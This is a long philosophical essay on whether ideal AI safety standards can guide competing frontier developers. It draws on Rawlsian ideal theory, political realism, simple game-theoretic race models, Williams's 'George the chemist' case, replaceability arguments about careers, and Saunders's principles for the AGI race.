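# Can ideal safety standards guide AI developers who compete for power?

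## The objection and the terms needed to state it

Safety standards for artificial intelligence (AI) are rules about what a company must do before it builds or releases a model. They matter most for frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest level of capability. One simple standard is that a developer must not train a more capable model until its safeguards are adequate. Suppose one developer accepts this rule, but its rivals ignore it and start on the next model as soon as they have the chips and the money. The developer must then either wait and risk falling behind or break a rule it believes to be right.

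Political philosophers have long argued over cases like this. Political realism is a family of views on which power, security and interest govern politics, so moral prescriptions must start from them. A realist can object that the standard is irrelevant because nobody can carry it out while rivals compete for power. This objection contains several claims, and most of the terms needed to distinguish them come from debates over the work of the American philosopher John Rawls.

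### Ideal and non-ideal theory

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls split the theory of justice into two parts. Ideal theory is the study of what justice requires, assuming that everyone complies with it and that conditions are favourable, meaning that a society is developed enough to put justice into practice. Non-ideal theory drops one or both of these assumptions. Rawls focused on the ideal part and gave only a few pages to people who must act while others behave unjustly. He thought ideal theory offered "the only basis for the systematic grasp" of these more pressing problems. In *Why Strict Compliance?* (2021), May points out two key features of Rawls's account: it assumes strict compliance, and it puts ideal theory ahead of non-ideal theory.

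The training standard is easy to defend as ideal theory. If every frontier developer waited for adequate safeguards, none would lose ground, and if engineers had reliable tests of adequacy, every developer would know when it could proceed. But a developer with careless rivals can't expect them all to wait, and it may well lack reliable tests too.

Later writers used "ideal" and "non-ideal" to cover more than Rawls's two assumptions. Valentini (2012), in *Ideal vs. Non-ideal Theory*, finds three contrasts in the literature: full versus partial compliance, utopian versus realistic theory, and end-state versus transitional theory.

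Partial compliance raises the question of how much people should do when others fail to do their part, and Valentini doubts that any one rule answers it. She imagines Sandra, a rich woman in an unjust society, who gives away the share that would end poverty if all the rich did the same. The others give nothing. Sandra could give far more with little sacrifice, and many people would think she should. Hugh spends five hours a week campaigning for reform. The campaign needs more people, so longer hours from Hugh would do little, and five may be all he owes. Jason knows that a large protest would save an activist from an unjust prison sentence, but also that nobody will join him. If he protests alone, the activist still goes to prison and Jason faces hostility for nothing. Valentini tentatively answers that people should do what is reasonably within their power to respond to injustice. Even a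 fair share seems unreasonable to ask of Jason, because it would achieve nothing. A developer that waits while others train might resemble Sandra or Jason, and the standard alone is not enough to tell which.

Utopian and realistic theories differ over which facts a theory of justice should take into account. For the philosopher G. A. Cohen, justice itself does not depend on facts; people consider facts later, when they weigh justice against other values and choose rules to live by. Rawls took some facts into account from the start, such as moderate scarcity and limited altruism. His realist critics want to include many more, such as selfishness, corruptibility and the existing distribution of power. Valentini sees a problem with including too few facts or too many. Suppose justice requires the rich to give 60% of their income to the poor. A theory that sets the requirement at 60% will motivate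 hardly anyone to give. A theory that takes selfishness as given may set it at 1%, which obscures how badly the rich are behaving. A safety standard based on the habits of the least careful developer would likewise obscure how badly developers are behaving.

End-state theory describes the goal, and transitional theory describes the steps towards it. Rawls thought that the steps make no sense without the goal. The economist Amartya Sen replied that people don't need a picture of perfect justice to see that a society with racial discrimination is less just than one without it, all else equal, just as they can compare two mountains without knowing the height of the tallest on Earth. The philosopher A. John Simmons accepted the point about mountains but argued that which of two small peaks is higher matters conclusively only if both lie on equally feasible paths to the highest. So a developer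 that delays one model by three months may improve things a little without knowing whether the delay brings general restraint any closer. A related difficulty is the problem of the second best, in which a partial move towards an ideal can be worse than none.

### Two kinds of realism

Realism has a longer history in the study of international relations than in recent political philosophy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Realism in International Relations*, realists in this older tradition take states as the main actors and stress that no government stands above them, so each state must see to its own survival.

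In *The Twenty Years' Crisis* (1939), the British historian E. H. Carr criticized thinkers he called utopians, who had put their faith in international law, public opinion and the League of Nations. They believed in a harmony of interests among nations, and Carr answered that privileged groups invoke this harmony "to justify and maintain their dominant position". He argued that powers content with the existing order preach peace because it protects what they have. But Carr did not want to abandon ideals. Rood (2025), in *E. H. Carr and Alfred Zimmern*, notes that Carr's opening chapter treats utopia and reality as two facets of political science, and that Carr thought sound political thought must have a place for both.

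Hans Morgenthau, who turned realism into a general theory of international politics, also believed that morality applies to states. In *Politics Among Nations* (1978), he held that universal moral principles apply to them only after being filtered through "the concrete circumstances of time and place". He considered prudence, the weighing of the consequences of alternative actions, the supreme virtue in politics. He argued that an individual may sacrifice himself for a principle, but a state has no right to make that sacrifice on behalf of the people in its care. Company directors can make the same argument on behalf of their shareholders and staff, though a firm's survival matters much less than a nation's.

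The newer realism is a view about how to do political theory. Bernard Williams's *In the Beginning Was the Deed* (2005) calls theories "political moralism" if they put morality before politics, whether as a source of goals or as a set of limits. Williams started with what he called the "first political question" of how to secure order, protection, safety, trust and the conditions of cooperation. He thought people cannot solve or even pose other political questions until they have some answer to this one. Raymond Geuss's *Philosophy and Real Politics* (2008) attacks an "ethics-first" approach that completes a theory of right action before looking at the historical situation. Geuss wanted theorists to begin with how institutions operate and what actually moves people. He thought ideals are politically relevant only so far as they influence behaviour.

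These are separate research programmes, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, contributors to the newer one pay little attention to the older. In *Realism in Normative Political Theory*, Rossi and Sleat (2014) define the newer one, realism, by the autonomy it gives to politics as a sphere with its own sources of norms. Realism in this sense is not a worry about feasibility, which concerns whether an agent could bring something about and how likely it is to succeed if it tries. Rossi and Sleat point out that such a realist could consistently demand the impossible. In *Can Realism Move Beyond a Methodenstreit?*, Rossi likewise distinguishes the dispute over ideal theory, which concerns feasibility, from the dispute over realism, which concerns how moral norms relate to political ones.

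The objection to the training standard therefore draws on three sources. Its picture of rivals without a common ruler comes from realism about states, and its stress on what agents can and will do comes from the dispute over feasibility. The idea that an ideal has no political effect if it motivates nobody comes from Geuss. The objection's conclusion is harsher than anything Carr or Morgenthau held.

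### The argument and its five forms

Set out in steps, the objection runs as follows.

1. A moral standard is relevant to an agent only if it can direct that agent's conduct towards the standard's own purpose.
2. Frontier developers compete for power, and no authority over all of them enforces the training standard.
3. Where agents compete for power without such an authority, a standard of restraint cannot direct any of them towards its purpose.
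4. So the training standard cannot direct any frontier developer towards its purpose.
5. So the training standard is irrelevant to frontier developers.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject one of the first three premises. Premise 2 applies to companies an idea that realists developed for states. The idea fits companies imperfectly because, unlike states, they are subject to governments that can regulate them. The premise is therefore most plausible for developers in different countries. The argument depends most on Premise 3, and people who assert it may have any of five reasons in mind.

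People who raise this objection may mean that developers *cannot* comply. On this version, a company that stopped to wait would run out of money or lose its staff, or its investors would install managers who would not wait. The standard then requires something outside the developer's power.

Or they may mean that developers *will not* comply, which is a claim about motive and leaves open whether they could. Morgenthau quotes George Washington's similar view that few people can keep sacrificing private interest to the common good, and that no institution based on the opposite assumption can succeed.

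A third group accepts that a conscientious developer could and would wait, but argues that waiting would make no difference because rivals would train the dangerous model anyway, at about the same time. The developer is in Jason's position, except that it risks its place in the industry, while Jason risked only unpopularity.

On a more pessimistic view, waiting makes things worse, because a developer that cares about safeguards falls behind and leaves the lead to developers that don't. Morgenthau's example of good motives with bad results was Neville Chamberlain. As far as Morgenthau could judge, the British prime minister appeased Germany to preserve peace, but his policy helped make the Second World War inevitable. The example is also awkward for realists, because two leading realists, Morgenthau and Carr, drew opposite lessons about the prudent course. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy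 describes appeasement as the logical conclusion of Carr's book.

The last version of premise 3 holds that the standard *disguises someone's interest*. A rule that slows every developer suits whoever is ahead, much as peace, in Carr's account, suits the predominant powers. The leader may sincerely believe in the rule. Morgenthau thought that all nations are tempted to present their own aims as moral purposes. Geuss went further in a remark that Rossi and Sleat quote, saying that ethics is "usually dead politics", the hand of a past victor still reaching for control. Under this version, the developer may comply and its compliance may have effects, but it serves a purpose other than the stated one.

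These forms of the objection need different evidence. A balance sheet is relevant to the claim that a developer cannot wait, but it is little help in determining whose interest the rule serves. Some of the forms also conflict. If waiting makes things worse because the careful developer loses the lead, then what that developer does matters a good deal, and the claim that it makes no difference is false.

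### Why the advice depends on the payoffs

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, makes premise 3 more precise. In this example, two developers, A and B, each decide once, without seeing the other's decision, whether to wait for adequate safeguards or to train at once. The illustrative numbers below measure how good each outcome is for the developer itself, with A's number first.

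In a prisoner's dilemma the payoffs look like this:

| | B waits | B trains |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A trains** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B waits, A gets 5 by training and 3 by waiting. If B trains, A gets 1 by training and 0 by waiting. Training is better for A in either case, and the same is true for B. So both train and each gets 1, though each would have gotten 3 if both had waited.

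Trusting B to wait does not give A a reason to wait. If B waits with probability *p*, waiting is worth 3*p* to A, and training is worth 5*p* + (1 − *p*), or 4*p* + 1. Training is therefore better by *p* + 1, which is positive for any *p* and grows as A becomes more confident that B will wait.

Now change a single payoff. Let a developer that trains while the other waits get 2 where it got 5 before, perhaps because a model without safeguards is likely to cause an accident that ruins its maker as well. The result is an assurance game:

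| | B waits | B trains |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A trains** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B waits, A now does best to wait too, getting 3 instead of 2. If B trains, A still does best to train, getting 1 instead of 0. Both waiting and both training are therefore stable, meaning that neither developer gains by switching alone. If *p* is the probability that B waits, A's expected payoff is 3*p* from waiting and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) = *p* + 1 from training, so A should wait when *p* is above one half.

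In the second game A needs assurance, good reason to believe that B will comply if A does. Hobbes thought people could not have this without a common power over them. The useful advice to A is to find out what B intends, make its own intentions easy for B to check, and wait once the probability that B will wait exceeds one half. In the first game this advice is useless or worse, and someone has to change the payoffs, for instance with a penalty on training. Any penalty above 2 makes waiting A's better choice whatever B does, since training would then yield less than 3 if B waits and less than 0 if B trains.

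In both games, a developer that waits while its rival trains gets the worst payoff, 0. The realist stresses this fact, but by itself it doesn't show which game the developers are playing. The tables also count harm to the public only to the extent that the developers care about it, so they cannot show whether restraint by only one developer makes the world safer or more dangerous.

### Judging conduct and directing it

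A standard can be used to judge what people have done or to tell them what to do. Valentini, following the political theorist Joseph Carens, argues that the two purposes call for different assumptions. A standard for judging how far a society falls short should not assume unjust conduct, or it will measure people against their own failings. A prescription that people are likely to follow has to take some of those failings into account. Geuss rejects an ethics-first view that, on his account, uses ideal theory for both purposes. Its proponents judge political actors by what the theory dictates. They often add that a good actor should follow the same theory, which is a further claim that needs its own defence.

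Premise 1 of the objection concerns only the use of a standard to direct conduct. If every frontier developer trained at once and the standard changed nobody's plans, an observer could still use it to judge that each of them did wrong, and how badly, just as one can use the figure of 60% to show what is wrong with a gift of 1%. To call the standard irrelevant for that purpose too, the objector must add that the only purpose of a moral standard is to direct conduct. Morgenthau would have disagreed, since he wrote that both individuals and states must judge political action by universal moral principles.

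The charge of disguised interest goes further than the other four forms of the objection because, if the training standard only protects whoever leads the race, it is bad for judging developers as well as for guiding them. Someone who raises one of the other four can still accept the standard's verdict on the developers. They deny only that the standard is action-guiding, meaning that a particular developer could use it to decide what to do next, given its actual rivals.

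## George the chemist and the claim that someone else will build it

Someone deciding whether to work for a weapons laboratory or an AI company may hear the realist's objection as advice that refusing the job will change nothing and may even make things worse. Bernard Williams gave the best-known example of this advice in Smart and Williams's *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), long before he wrote about realism.

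George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. His health is poor, and his wife's job leaves nobody to look after their small children properly. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid post in a laboratory that does research on chemical and biological weapons. George says he can't accept, because he opposes such weapons. The older man isn't keen on them either, but he points out that the laboratory will carry on without George. He also knows that if George refuses, the post will go to a man with no such scruples, who would probably pursue the research with greater zeal. He is making the offer partly because this man's zeal alarms him.

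George seems free to take the job if the research will go ahead at the same pace whoever does it, and perhaps he ought to take it if he would slow the research down. Williams thought that utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most welfare overall, implies that George should obviously accept, and he thought this answer was wrong.

### Glover on making no difference

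The simpler part of the older chemist's case is the no-difference argument:

1. An act is wrong only if it makes the outcome worse than it would otherwise have been.
2. If I refuse this work, someone else will do it with the same results.
3. So it is not wrong for me to do it.

The British philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the argument that someone else will do it anyway in a 1975 essay, which appeared in Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (2003). He saw that it would excuse even working as a hired killer or as a torturer for the South African police, since someone will always be willing to do these jobs. But he also thought that anyone who judges acts by their consequences, as he did, would find it very hard to refute.

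Glover separated the no-difference argument, that someone else will build it anyway, from the claim that one person's contribution is too small to matter. He imagined 100 armed bandits who raid a village, each eating one villager's bowl of 100 beans. A week later they return with moral doubts, so each takes a single bean from every bowl, reasoning that nobody can notice the loss of one bean. The villagers go just as hungry. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for his fraction of the total harm. By the same reasoning, an engineer can't excuse a contribution to a dangerous model by saying it was small. But this doesn't answer the no-difference argument, in which another bandit would take the same bean if the first did not.

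He also rejected the question "What if everyone did that?" If the description of the act includes the fact that someone else will do the work if George refuses, the question has the same answer as asking about George alone. If the description leaves out how other people will behave, acting on the answer can be disastrous. For example, a state in a balance of terror might disarm because it would be good if every state did so, and then be destroyed because no other state had.

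Glover put more trust in side effects. A scientist who refuses can look for more useful research, which the other candidates are less likely to do. His refusal may slightly lower the standing of weapons research among his colleagues, and he can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. If he takes the job and works as slowly as he can without getting fired, he has to deceive people constantly, and Glover doubted that anyone can easily confine such a habit to one part of life. Some effects also reinforce themselves, which Glover called spirals. For example, when people stop buying a currency, confidence in it falls and even fewer people buy it. One resignation might likewise make another more likely, though nobody can predict where such a spiral will begin.

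Glover admitted that side effects don't always favour refusing the job. They may favour taking it if the scientist is obscure and has a large family and no other prospects, much like George. Williams agreed that George was too little known for his choice to set a precedent. A prominent AI researcher's choice, however, could set one.

### When replacement is uncertain

The older chemist is certain that the zealous candidate will take the job if George refuses it. Few people who refuse a job can be so sure, and whether they should refuse depends on how likely it is that someone else will take it.

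Suppose the rival would advance the weapons programme by 100 units and George would advance it by 60, while an empty post would not advance it at all. If *q* is the probability that the rival fills the post when George refuses, refusing advances the programme by 100*q* units on average, and accepting advances it by 60. George therefore does less harm by refusing whenever *q* is below 0.6. If he would be only slightly slower than his rival, at 95 units, that threshold rises to 0.95.

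| Chance of replacement | George refuses | George accepts and does 60 | George accepts and does 95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90 | 60 | 95 |
| 50% | 50 | 60 | 95 |

Accepting the weapons job is better than refusing it only if replacement is very likely and George would work much more slowly than his rival. Accepting is even harder to justify if he could do useful research elsewhere. If that research would offset 20 units of harm, he should take the weapons job only if *q* is above 0.8, even at his slower pace.

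George could also do more harm than the rival. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a guide from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, points out that a job offer is some evidence that the person will do the work better than the next candidate, which counts against taking the job if the work is harmful. If George turns out to be the better chemist and advances the weapons by 110 units despite his scruples, he ought to refuse even if the rival is certain to replace him.

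If George takes the post, his rival is still free to work elsewhere. Todd (2012) argues in *Which ethical careers make a difference?* that one decision sets off a chain of replacements, and that comparing two candidates covers only the first. Suppose the rival is certain to take the post if George refuses, and would do 100 units of harm in it. If George accepts, he does 60 units of harm, but the rival may fill a similar post that would otherwise have stayed empty and do 100 units there. If the chance of that is above 40%, accepting does more harm than refusing. The chance is higher in an industry that is short of skilled people, and 80,000 Hours takes the high salaries and fast hiring at frontier developers as signs of such a shortage.

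### Integrity and complicity

Williams replied that people have a special responsibility for what they do themselves, as opposed to what others do. His reply does not depend on odds. Someone may have built his life around opposing a kind of weapon, and Williams thought it absurd to ask him to set that commitment aside because other people's projects have changed which action would have the best consequences.

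Glover compared this outlook to the Russian novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn's line that the lie may come into the world, but not through him. Glover admired people who live this way, but he thought it a mistake to infer that they always choose rightly, because other people may suffer when they refuse to take part in wrongdoing.

MacAskill (2014) defends the older chemist's reasoning in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*. He argues that if a charity worker saves ten lives a week and her replacement would have saved nine, she makes a difference of one life a week. He likewise subtracts the harm a replacement would have done from the harm done by someone in a controversial job. MacAskill grants Williams's verdict on George for the sake of argument, but thinks few cases are like George's. Many people have no deep commitment against the job they are considering, and some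 commitments rest on a mistake. Friedrich Engels worked for a capitalist firm, in a job he hated, to pay for Karl Marx's research, and MacAskill sees no lack of integrity in that.

Integrity can give George a reason to refuse the job even if his refusal wouldn't delay the weapons by a day. That reason concerns his own part in making them, so it works as a reply to the realist only if the standard is partly meant to keep people from taking part in such work. The training standard exists to keep developers from building dangerous models, and an engineer's resignation may preserve her integrity without delaying the model's release.

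A charge of complicity can concern how the agent profits. Christensen, in *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*, studies politicians who defend arms sales to oppressive governments by saying that the buyers would get their weapons elsewhere. When Hong Kong's police used British tear gas on pro-democracy protesters in 2014, the foreign secretary, Philip Hammond, replied that they could have bought it from the United States. Christensen sketches the answer that the seller wrongs the victims by treating their plight as an opportunity for gain. A funeral director also profits from misfortune, but does so by easing it. Christensen borrows an example from the philosopher Victor Tadros, in which a soldier about to kill a villager offers Jim some jellybeans to do it instead. The villager is no worse off if Jim accepts, yet accepting is surely wrong.

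This reply is weaker when the agent does reduce the harm. MacAskill cites Oskar Schindler, who deliberately ran his munitions factories for the Nazis less efficiently than a replacement would have, and used the proceeds to save 1,200 Jews. A developer that justifies its work by citing careless rivals has to show that its case is closer to Schindler's than to the arms seller's. It also has to check the evidence before it acts. Christensen argues that an official who approves a sale without checking the evidence seems to act wrongly, even if the sale makes no difference.

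### Founding or joining a frontier developer

People who favour working at frontier developers mostly argue that they can reduce the danger, and seldom that their taking the job makes no difference. 80,000 Hours recommends some jobs in safety research, security and policy, even at a company that increases the danger overall. It also takes seriously the idea that an unusually responsible company could lower the risk from less cautious projects by moving faster, or lead its rivals to improve by setting an example. But it thinks the bare argument that someone else would do the job anyway is weak. Its rule of thumb is to avoid work that mainly speeds up progress towards transformative AI, though it allows exceptions. If someone believes a job is harmful, it sees a strong common-sense case for not doing it, even if someone else would.

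Other writings are more negative. In *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job* (2017), MacAskill himself concluded that taking a directly harmful job to do more good is a mistake in the vast majority of cases. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* criticizes 80,000 Hours for promoting jobs at the frontier developers OpenAI and Anthropic instead of tracking the "harmful race dynamics" between them.

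Founding a company is less like George's case, because there is no vacant post for someone else to fill. If a founder holds back, the industry may just have one fewer competitor. Christensen notes that an extra firm in an arms market can drive down prices, so that a brutal regime can buy more weapons. Similarly, an extra AI developer might make the others hurry.

A small change in the rivals' behaviour can decide whether the company should exist. Suppose that without the company, the first dangerous model has a 20% chance of causing a disaster. The company has a one in four chance of building that model first, and would cut the risk to 10% if it did. If nothing else changes, founding the company lowers the overall risk to 17.5%. But if the extra competition leads the rivals to cut corners, and the risk from their models rises to 24%, the overall risk becomes 20.5%, so founding the company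 makes a disaster more likely even though its founders are just as careful.

### The race that the argument creates

Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, turn this effect on rivals into a general objection. They imagine OpenMind, a company that in 2080 runs Emma, an emulation of a human brain, and mistreats her while making her safe to use. OpenMind might argue that treating Emma well would cause delays and let less ethical companies capture the market. Bradley and Saad reply that this rationale is "perversely self-fulfilling", because if every company acts on it, they create the competition that each of them fears, and they would have much less to fear if they all ignored it.

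An AI company's rivals may be hurrying partly because the company is, whereas George's rival would be just as zealous whatever George did.

Still, the objection describes what would happen if all the companies changed course, which one company can't bring about alone. Glover's disarming state made the same mistake. The objection therefore has little force in a prisoner's dilemma, but more in an assurance game, where a company can remove its rival's reason to race by showing that it will wait. Bradley and Saad concede that the objection may not be decisive, because the ethics of technological races is so difficult. They add that OpenMind, as the front runner, has a special burden to avoid contributing to a dangerous race, which seems right if the others are hurrying mainly to catch up with it.

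### Saunders's principles

William Saunders spent three years at OpenAI, on teams preparing for systems smarter than the people supervising them. Saunders, in *Principles for the AGI Race*, uses AGI, artificial general intelligence, to mean AI that can do roughly most things a human can. On his definition, a developer is racing when it does something that would otherwise be bad because it thinks its own victory is better for the world than someone else's. He imagines himself joining the Manhattan Project to stop Hitler from getting the atomic bomb first. He hopes that he would then have followed the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who resigned once it was clear that Hitler would not get it. Saunders wants rules that limit the damage if the case for racing is wrong, and he proposes eight:

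1. Seek the broadest and most legitimate authority possible for high-risk decisions.
2. Don't impose significant risks on others without overwhelming evidence of net benefit.
3. When racing, have an exit strategy.
4. Keep accurate intelligence about the race.
5. Weigh how bad it would be for the opponent to win against the risks of racing.
6. Seriously attempt alternatives to racing.
7. Don't give power to people or structures that nobody can hold to account.
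8. Notice when you can't uphold your own principles.

The no-difference argument depends on intelligence about the race (4) and an honest comparison with the opponent (5), so it doesn't weaken the case for either standard. George needs them to estimate how likely he is to be replaced and how much his care would differ from his replacement's. If those estimates change, the excuse no longer holds, so a developer that relies on it also needs a plan for stopping (3). Saunders suggests that a company could stop trying to make its models more capable and work on making them more reliable, rather than send everyone home. Alternatives to racing (6) become more important if rivals are sure to fill any gap, because an agreement may then be the only way to change the outcome. Saunders adds that negotiation takes few resources compared with racing. Broader authority (1) can slow a developer down and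 reduce secrecy, but its minimum, involving people without a conflict of interest, should rarely make a developer lose its lead.

The rule against imposing risks (2) is more vulnerable to this argument. A developer can say that training a dangerous model adds no risk if a rival would train one anyway. The risk is large compared with a world in which nobody trains such a model, but it may be zero compared with a world in which the rival does. To guard against this argument, Saunders wants a high standard of proof, with independent review, equal rigour about costs and benefits, and a margin wide enough to absorb errors. He suggests that benefits of 1.1 times the costs would not be enough, but ten times might be. The founders in the example above could not meet that standard, because a slightly different guess about their rivals turned the benefit into a harm.

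Saunders began to think about these rules while OpenAI was drafting its preparedness framework, a policy for measuring dangerous capabilities. The draft did not rule out releasing a system rated "Critical", the most severe level. A senior executive asked, in effect, whether one couldn't imagine wanting to deploy such a system. Saunders and several colleagues argued that OpenAI should commit not to release systems at the top two levels unless it could first reduce the risk. OpenAI adopted that commitment. They had turned a principle into a company rule while OpenAI was competing with other developers, although the chief executive still decided whether a system was safe enough.

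Engineers face George's choice again when they decide whether to withhold power from unaccountable people (7) and whether to leave when their principles fail (8), which Saunders calls the safest default. The no-difference argument applies most strongly to a junior engineer whom the company can replace within weeks. As Glover's discussion of side effects suggests, her departure matters mainly because of what other people learn from it. But when Saunders resigned, departing employees could lose vested shares, worth millions of dollars in some cases, under OpenAI's exit agreements if they criticized the company. Engineers who signed could still leave, but they couldn't warn anyone. OpenAI began to undo the agreements only after they became public.

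## AI races in mathematical models and in an experiment

Whether founding another AI company makes a disaster more likely depends on how far competition leads its rivals to cut corners on safety. Realists tend to say that competition forces developers to cut corners, which can mean several things. A developer may be unable to act safely because waiting would put it out of business. It may be able to wait, but only by losing something it already has, such as its lead. Or it may do well by being careful but do better by being careless. The first would excuse a developer outright. Whether a loss would excuse it depends on how large the loss is and what the developer's caution would achieve.

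Game theorists who model AI races let every player choose to be safe. Their results can therefore show what puts safe players at a disadvantage, but not that safe conduct is impossible.

### A race with a single winner

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Their model works as follows:

1. Each team has a capability, a number between 0 and some maximum.
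2. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
3. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first.
4. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. The losers' precautions make no difference.
5. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 minus its enmity if another team's AI works. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

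Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is ahead by 0.2, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the follower can win only by choosing a level below *s* − 0.2. Winning that way is worth almost *s* − 0.2 to the follower. Losing is worth 0.5*s*, because the leader's AI works with probability *s* and its success is worth 0.5 to the follower. The follower will therefore undercut the leader whenever *s* − 0.2 is greater than 0.5*s*, which happens when *s* is above 0.4. So the leader chooses 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%.

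In general, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1:

| Lead | Enmity 0.25 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

In this model, halving the enmity between teams improves safety as much as doubling the leader's lead. A leader whose lead is at least as large as the enmity can be completely safe and still win. Two equally capable teams with any enmity between them take no precautions.

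Enmity is partly an attitude, so the model supports realism less than it seems to. A realist takes the desire to win as given, but Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing it by building trust, sharing technology or merging projects. Sharing the winnings might also help, since a team has less to fear from losing if the winner has promised to give away much of its profit. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* extends a race model to include such promises. In the extended model, firms benefit from making them in a wide range of scenarios, and do so more often when the competition is more dangerous.

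In the model's example, the follower's safety level is 0.2, just low enough for it to win if the leader becomes any more careful. If the leader adopts complete safety (a level of 1) regardless of its rival, and the follower stays at 0.2, the follower wins and the chance of disaster rises from 60% to 80%. The leader's payoff falls from 0.4 to 0.1. This is the pessimistic form of the realist objection, in which one developer's restraint makes things worse.

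But the result changes if the leader can publicly bind itself to a safety level before the follower chooses. The follower then does best to win with a safety level just below 0.8. The chance of disaster falls to about 20%, and the leader still gets about 0.4, because a rival's success is worth half as much to it as its own. The commitment has to be binding, since a leader free to change its mind could win the race back by lowering its safety level slightly below 1.

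Armstrong and colleagues also found that knowing teams' capabilities can increase the risk of disaster. For two teams with an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, the chance of disaster is 50% if nobody knows any team's capability, even their own, 78% if each team knows only its own, and 67% if all capabilities are public. With five teams, the figures are 80%, 86% and 83%. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) presents a related model of races between countries. In that model, public information is likewise less risky than private information, except where a small advantage in capability is likely to decide the race.

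### How unsafe conduct spreads

Teams in the Armstrong model choose once and reason perfectly. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) uses evolutionary game theory, in which players tend to copy strategies that earn more. Its developers race over many rounds. Safe developers give up some earnings to take precautions, while unsafe developers move faster but risk a setback that wipes out their earnings. A third type starts safe and then copies what its rival did in the previous round.

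The main results are for short races with a very large prize. Suppose two safe developers who share the prize each earn 1 per unit of time, and unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast but have a risk *p* of a setback. Two unsafe developers then earn 1.5(1 − *p*) each. An unsafe developer racing a safe one takes the whole prize and earns 3(1 − *p*), while the safe one gets almost nothing.

| Risk of setback | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against safe | Safe against unsafe | What spreads |
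|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 0 | Unsafe |
| 60% | 1 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0 | Unsafe |
| 70% | 1 | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0 | Unsafe |
| 90% | 1 | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0 | Safe |

Developers do better if all are safe than if all are unsafe when the risk exceeds 1 − 1/*s*, where *s* is the speed of an unsafe developer relative to a safe one. But safe conduct spreads only when the risk exceeds 1 − 1/(3*s*). At a speed of 1.5, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. If the risk is between the two, developers who copy one another end up unsafe, even though they would all do better if all were safe.

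The range between the thresholds contains both games described earlier. At a risk of 60%, the developers are in a prisoner's dilemma. At 70%, they are in an assurance game, but a developer does better by being safe only if it is at least 82% sure that its rival will be safe. Unsafe conduct still spreads at this risk, because a developer that meets safe and unsafe rivals equally often earns 0.5 on average by being safe and about 0.68 by being unsafe.

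In a long race, where the final prize is so far off that developers care more about what they earn along the way, safe and conditionally safe players take over even at a risk of 60%. So the realist premise is more plausible for developers who think they are close to a decisive breakthrough.

Below the 33% threshold, two unsafe developers earn more than two safe ones. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (Han, 2022) reports that punishing all unsafe conduct reduces it where it does harm, but also suppresses it below the threshold, where it makes development faster and more profitable. If only developers that have broken a voluntary safety commitment face sanctions, unsafe conduct still falls sharply in the middle range, and the useful risk-taking continues.

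This argument against blanket sanctions depends on whose welfare counts. Han and colleagues measure welfare as the average benefit to developers, which leaves out people outside the race. They find the same thresholds when a setback also hurts the other developers. But if a setback could kill members of the public, a risk worth taking for the developers could still be a bad one for everyone else, and the case for punishing all unsafe conduct would be stronger.

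### The number of rivals

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety lowers the risk of "doom", an existential catastrophe. When the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms put a larger share into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

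When there are more than a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though the winner can now expect to lose more than it gains from achieving AGI. Dziuda explains in an account of the paper published by the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026) that a catastrophe hits a firm whether or not it races, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

As an example with made-up numbers, suppose a firm gains 100 from building AGI successfully, loses 100 in a catastrophe, and gets nothing if a rival succeeds. If the risk of catastrophe is 60%, the firm expects −20 if it wins the race and −60 if a rival does. A firm with an even chance of winning therefore expects −40 if it races, which is better than −60 if it drops out and lets the rival win. Every firm would prefer that nobody built AGI, but none wants to drop out while a rival is still racing.

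That reasoning assumes the rival would be just as reckless if the firm left. If the firm's departure let the rival slow down, and the risk fell to 20%, the firm's expected payoff from leaving would be only −20, and it ought to leave. One departure changes little in a crowded market, so the reasoning for staying is stronger there than in a two-firm race.

Mergers, credible commitments to slower development and a cautious public project can each improve welfare in some conditions. According to UChicago Harris, a firm that convincingly commits to more safety should lead its competitors to slow down too, which can leave all of them better off. By reducing each firm's resources, limits on computing power always delay AGI, but when there are few firms they may also make it less safe, because each firm has less to spend on safety as well as on speed.

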